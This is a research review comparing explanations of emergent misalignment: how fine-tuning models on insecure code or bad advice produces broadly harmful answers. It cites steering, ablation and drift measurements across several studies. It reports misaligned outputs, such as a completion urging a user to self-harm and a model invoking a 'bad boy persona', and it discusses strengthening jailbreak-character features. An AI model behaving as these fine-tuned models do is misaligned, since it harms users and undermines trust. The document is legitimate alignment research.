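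An ablation confirmed that the difference matters for behaviour. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. If the two models shared a direction that caused misalignment, both ablations should have lowered the rate. The rise is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues do not report the effect of removing a random direction, which would show how much any ablation disturbs this model. In a similar test on Qwen, Drake and Eberstadt found that removing a code-derived direction from a medical model did not eliminate its misalignment.

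Drake and Eberstadt also compared directions from four datasets, rescaling the activations as they had for the base and instruct models. All six cosines were between 0.03 and 0.27. Rescaling lowered the cosine between financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04, which suggests that some of the high figures for advice datasets reflect the general shape of the activation space. Noise in the estimates cannot explain such low values, since directions from repeated training runs on the same code data had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Code and medical advice were the closest pair, although they were almost perpendicular in Olmo. The two papers therefore differ on which datasets resemble each other, but neither found one direction common to all of them.

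Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads according to how closely a new prompt resembles the training data. Before fine-tuning, they took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured the distance between the model's activation on each one and its average activation on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, they scored the answers for "evilness". Prompts closer to the training data tended to get worse answers, with an average rank correlation of -0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was -0.07.

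The correlation of -0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts any single answer, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from whichever layer gave the best result for each model. With the advice datasets, open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a harmful answer, also tended to lie closer to the training data. Insecure code did not show this pattern, yet its correlations were still strong.

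The team ran the same test on models instructed to be evil. These models gave worse answers on average than the fine-tuned models, but distance from the training data had almost no consistent relation to how bad the answers were. Fine-tuning on insecure code is therefore not the same as switching the whole model to an evil character.

These results are a problem for any explanation based on a single axis, but less of a problem for OpenAI's version of amplification. Wang and colleagues found ten relevant features, which different datasets activated in different proportions, and insecure code again had the most distinctive pattern. A persona account can allow for several characters, each more active on some prompts than on others, but it is harder to defend if it requires one misaligned persona that every dataset strengthens equally.

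Giordani's account depends more heavily on a common axis, which Li and colleagues did not measure. Fine-tuning could still weaken one alignment direction in every model, with the training data determining what kind of misbehaviour follows. But Giordani found similar drift towards the base model on harmless and harmful datasets. If that drift caused the bad answers, they should not become much rarer as prompts become less similar to the training data. Li and colleagues found that they do, with a correlation of -0.64, in the same Qwen coding model trained on the same insecure code. Giordani compared whole datasets, so measuring drift prompt by prompt might still show more of it where the answers are worse.

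## Tests of erosion against amplification

On the erosion account, fine-tuning a base model on insecure code should have little effect, because the model has no assistant training to erode and is already in the state that erosion would return it to. On the amplification account, the misaligned persona comes from pretraining, so a base model should also be susceptible to emergent misalignment.

The accounts also differ on harmless fine-tuning, such as training on secure code, which can erode assistant habits too. If this erosion causes misalignment, two models that drift equally far along the alignment axis should misbehave about equally, whatever data they were trained on. If a persona causes it, only models that move towards the persona should misbehave.

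Giordani's claim that the base model's own behaviour returns also implies that the fine-tuned model should behave no worse than the base model on the same questions. The weaker claim, that fine-tuning merely removes some alignment, does not imply this.

### Models with little alignment to lose

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the same base model that Giordani used, on secure and on insecure code. The fine-tuned models answered every question with code, so the team put the test questions inside a small web application and had the models fill in the replies. Some replies looked misaligned only because they contained a dangerous command. The team therefore raised the coherence threshold from 50 to 95 and checked by hand that the remaining bad answers usually contained more than insecure code.

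The base models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, far above that of those trained on secure code and also above that of instruct models tested in the same way. Betley and colleagues warn against relying on the exact numbers, because a reply that makes the page display "join my cult" is both a security flaw and a misaligned answer. In the published reviews of *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a referee objected that the web-application setting was too close to the training data for the results to count as emergent misalignment. The authors replied with completions unrelated to security, including one that tells a bored user to hurt themselves.

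The effect depends heavily on how the training text labels the speakers. In conference slides, Betley and colleagues compare base models that learned from the same code under two sets of labels:

| Training data | "User" and "Assistant" | "User_1" and "User_2" |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 58.2% misaligned | 5.6% misaligned |
| Secure code | 2.6% misaligned | 1.6% misaligned |

Calling the author of the insecure code an assistant raised the rate about tenfold, plausibly because the base model had already learned some idea of an AI assistant from its pretraining text and the fine-tuning turned that character bad. Drake and Eberstadt note that modern pretraining data may include text written by aligned models, so a base model may already have some alignment. A defender of erosion could argue that fine-tuning removed even this small amount. But the model cannot have regressed to its base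 state, because it started there. The result therefore rules out regression as a general explanation of emergent misalignment, though instruct models could in principle become misaligned by a different route.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested assistants that had no safety training. One was a "helpful-only" GPT-4o. Its developers had removed safety-related questions and refusals from its training data, then trained it to answer every query. Before further fine-tuning, it scored 7% on OpenAI's misalignment test because of a few narrow faults, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the ordinary GPT-4o after the same fine-tuning.

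The team also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The helpful-only version, which had less safety training to lose, became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. If losing safety training were the cause, the helpful-only version should have changed less. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. After training, the helpful-only model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning, which fits amplification.

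Helpful-only models have still learned to follow instructions and give useful answers. Giordani counts all instruction training as alignment, so fine-tuning on bad advice could erode that too. The helpful-only results are therefore good evidence that the loss of safety training is not the cause, but they do not refute his broader account.

### Measuring both movements in the same models

Betley and colleagues had earlier trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the instruct model that Giordani studied, on secure and insecure code separately and tested it every ten steps. Early in training, the probabilities of misaligned answers shifted quickly with both datasets. After about 40 steps, they kept rising with insecure code but levelled off or fell with secure code. This pattern would fit a general early change that even harmless fine-tuning causes, followed by one specific to the insecure data,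 but the team did not measure what changed inside the models.

Drake and Eberstadt, of the University of Oxford, made that kind of measurement in July 2026. They cite Giordani for the erosion reading and argue that the two accounts lead to different geometric predictions. They fine-tuned the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of either insecure or secure code, using either rank-32 LoRA or full fine-tuning, which produced eight kinds of model. They collected 800 answers per run to Betley and colleagues' eight questions. The misalignment rate is the share of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned, so incoherent answers lower it.

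For each model, they computed the drift, which is the model's average activation on a fixed set of texts minus that of the model it started from. They then compared the drift with two directions in the late layers, the alignment axis and a persona direction. These two directions are almost perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.04 to 0.06.

| Starting model | Code | Method | Movement along alignment axis | Cosine with persona direction | Misaligned answers |
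|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Insecure | LoRA | -58.8 | +0.112 | 3.41% |
| Instruct | Secure | LoRA | -62.2 | +0.001 | 0.10% |
| Instruct | Insecure | Full | -123.1 | -0.104 | 0.34% |
| Instruct | Secure | Full | -117.2 | -0.052 | 0.18% |
| Base | Insecure | LoRA | +13.0 | +0.148 | 1.84% |
| Base | Secure | LoRA | +6.6 | -0.007 | 0.43% |
| Base | Insecure | Full | -38.3 | -0.071 | 0.06% |
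| Base | Secure | Full | -17.4 | +0.002 | 0.09% |

Positive movement along the alignment axis is movement from the base model toward the instruct model. Each row's geometric figures come from one training run, and its misalignment rates come from four. The rates for secure code are calculated from the differences that Drake and Eberstadt report between the two datasets.

All four instruct models moved towards the base. The cosine of their drift with the alignment axis was between -0.75 and -0.80, so the axis accounts for 56% to 64% of the drift's squared length. Giordani had found such a drift but did not report how much of the total change it made up. The erosion he described is real and large in these models.

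But the amount of erosion does not predict how often a model gives misaligned answers. With LoRA, the instruct model trained on secure code moved slightly further towards the base than the one trained on insecure code, yet it gave almost no misaligned answers. Full fine-tuning on insecure code moved the instruct model about twice as far, but only 0.34% of its answers were misaligned. The base model trained with LoRA on insecure code moved the opposite way, towards the instruct model, yet 1.84% of its answers were misaligned. Erosion along this axis was therefore neither enough to cause misalignment nor necessary for it.

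Movement towards the persona direction matches the behaviour much better. It appears only in the two LoRA models trained on insecure code, which are also the two with clearly raised misalignment. But the movement is small. In the instruct model, the drift has a cosine of 0.112 with the persona direction, which corresponds to just over 1% of the drift's squared length, so nearly all of the change from fine-tuning is in other directions.

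In the same experiments, the original base model gave misaligned answers 11 times in 2,000 (0.55%) without any fine-tuning or steering. Among coherent answers, its rate was no higher than 1.1%. An instruct model that simply reverted to this state would misbehave less often than the 3.41% measured after LoRA on insecure code. This is evidence against the "re-emergent" part of Giordani's title in particular, because most of the misbehaviour is in excess of the base model's rate.

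### Intervening on the persona direction

A small movement that accompanies misalignment might still be a by-product, so Drake and Eberstadt tested whether the persona direction can cause misalignment. They took the direction from one fine-tuned model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining, which they call a transplant. Over three training runs, the transplants produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, against about 1.1% for random directions of the same size. In a larger test, a direction from the misaligned instruct model raised the base model's rate from 0.55% to 3.55%. The base model had no assistant training to erode, so the added direction must have caused the rise.

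The direction did not produce misalignment in two instruction-tuned models, even after Drake and Eberstadt adjusted the steering strength. One of these was the instruct model after full fine-tuning on insecure code, and it had already drifted a long way towards the base model. Something in instruction training may block the persona from showing, and the drift along the alignment axis evidently did not remove that block. Their paper is not fully consistent on this point, since another passage describes steering a base model as mainly damaging its coherence.

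For the ablation, they needed a more misaligned model, so they used an instruct model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Removing its own persona direction from the most effective group of layers cut misaligned answers from about 21% to about 10%, while removing a random direction left the rate near 22%. Removing the persona direction from all layers cut the rate to 3.1% but also made the answers less coherent. The persona direction therefore accounts for much of this model's misbehaviour. The ablation provides no direct evidence about models trained on insecure code, the data Giordani used.

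In a related experiment, Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from its persona direction during training on bad medical advice. When they tested it without steering, about 50% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 24% after ordinary training. They think the training compensated for the steering by strengthening the persona more than it otherwise would have.

All these interventions act on the persona direction. Drake and Eberstadt measured movement along the alignment axis but did not add the axis back to a misaligned model or remove it from an aligned one. Their evidence against erosion therefore comes from comparisons between models, while amplification also has causal evidence.

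### How far the comparison reaches

The misalignment rates are low. A rate of 3.41% is about 27 answers in 800, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap between insecure and secure code runs from 0.84 to 6.28 percentage points. Individual training runs also varied a lot. The 5.1% that Drake and Eberstadt reported for rank 32 in their comparison of ranks came from a single run, while another run gave only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers. They left that run out of the transplant average because one misaligned answer was too little to define a persona direction. The lack of misalignment after full fine-tuning was more consistent and held in all four runs.

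The persona direction came from misaligned LoRA models, including the two trained on insecure code that then scored highest on it. This overlap could inflate their scores. But the pattern held over five LoRA runs for each dataset, and the models trained on secure code stayed near zero, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one model.

The training format is a more serious problem for the erosion measurement. To treat base and instruct models alike, Drake and Eberstadt trained them all on plain text, without the markers that separate chat turns. This format alone may make an instruct model drift towards its base model. If so, it could account for much of the nearly equal drift in all four instruct models and hide a smaller amount of erosion caused by insecure code. The difference in behaviour remained in the normal chat format (2.1% for insecure code, about zero for secure code),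 but Drake and Eberstadt report no drift measurements for that format.

The alignment axis is so broad that two models could also move equally far along it while only one lost something important for safety. A narrower erosion account is compatible with this, but Giordani's own use of the axis is not, because he built his axis in the same way and treated movement along it as erosion.

Finally, the grid covers only one model family and leaves out the coding model that Giordani studied. Drake and Eberstadt avoided that model because its base version tends to answer in code. To check their methods, they reproduced Betley and colleagues' training on its instruct version, and 6.6% of the trained model's coherent answers were misaligned, but they did not measure its drift. In Google's Gemma-2-27B, the same data taught the model to write more insecure code but raised broad misalignment only from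 0.5% to 1.7%. The balance between erosion and amplification could also differ between models.

### Evidence that some alignment is lost

Other studies have found losses that fit the erosion account better than they fit movement along a broad axis. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to stop refusing requests in one subject, either cybersecurity or safety. They then measured refusals in seven subjects, including bias, toxicity and privacy. The models also refused less in subjects outside the training, and removing refusals about safety had the wider effect. The loss tended to spread to subjects that the model's early layers represented similarly to the trained one. Adding a small set of normal examples from the affected subjects largely restored refusals in them.

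This is close to what Giordani proposed, since damage in one subject spread through representations shared with others. But the outcome was a drop in refusals, which Mushtaq and colleagues call emergent misalignment, whereas the insecure-code models mostly kept refusing. Betley and colleagues made the same distinction in their reply to the *Nature* referee, who had argued that narrow data could simply make a model unlearn refusal. An earlier version of the unlearning paper, *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), leaves to future work a comparison of the models' internal representations before and after training. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a loss in one subject can spread to others, but it doesn't show that the models moved back towards their base models.

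Vetter and colleagues offer stronger evidence of a loss in models that are misaligned in the usual sense. They compared models fine-tuned on harmful advice with the same models fine-tuned on good advice about the same subjects, which cancels out changes that any fine-tuning on those subjects would cause. The harmful advice weakened features for safety, assistant identity, crisis response and empathetic language. This loss is therefore specific to the harmful data, and Drake and Eberstadt's broad axis could easily have missed it.

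Restoring such features repaired much of the behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, strengthening a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers after training on bad medical advice from 22.92% to 1.67%. In Qwen2.5-7B, strengthening a feature for safety and consent warnings cut them from 20.74% to 2.50%. But these repairs do not show that the loss caused the misalignment, since a strong enough assistant signal might override a malicious persona. To test whether the loss was the cause, Vetter and colleagues would have had to weaken the same features in well-behaved models, as OpenAI did in GPT-4o with mostly harmless results.

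They did strengthen persona features in well-behaved models. Strengthening one feature linked to harmful jailbreak characters made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Their results therefore fit a combination of loss and amplification, but give clearer causal evidence that amplification can produce misalignment. They did not compare these models with the pretrained base models, so they cannot show whether the weakened features returned to their base-model levels.

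Fine-tuning may also damage an ability that predates alignment. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that misaligned models partly lose the ability to keep different characters distinct and consistent. They had four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, play 100 characters and answer a 30-item morality questionnaire ten times as each character. They compared the original version of each model with a version fine-tuned on secure code and another fine-tuned on insecure code.

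After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 73% of the time, compared with 19% before fine-tuning and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. Costa and Vicente's measure of how consistent the characters were across repetitions fell by an average of 75% after insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after secure code, so most of that loss comes with fine-tuning on code in general. The model kept its general ability, with no statistically detectable drop on a broad test of knowledge.

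In Qwen3-235B, the only model whose activations Costa and Vicente examined, the activations for 1,000 different characters varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code than before fine-tuning or after training on secure code. This narrowing is a loss, but it fits poorly with a return to the base model, because a model going back to its pretrained state should recover a wide range of characters. Costa and Vicente did not test a pretrained model, and they use "base" for the chat model before their own fine-tuning.
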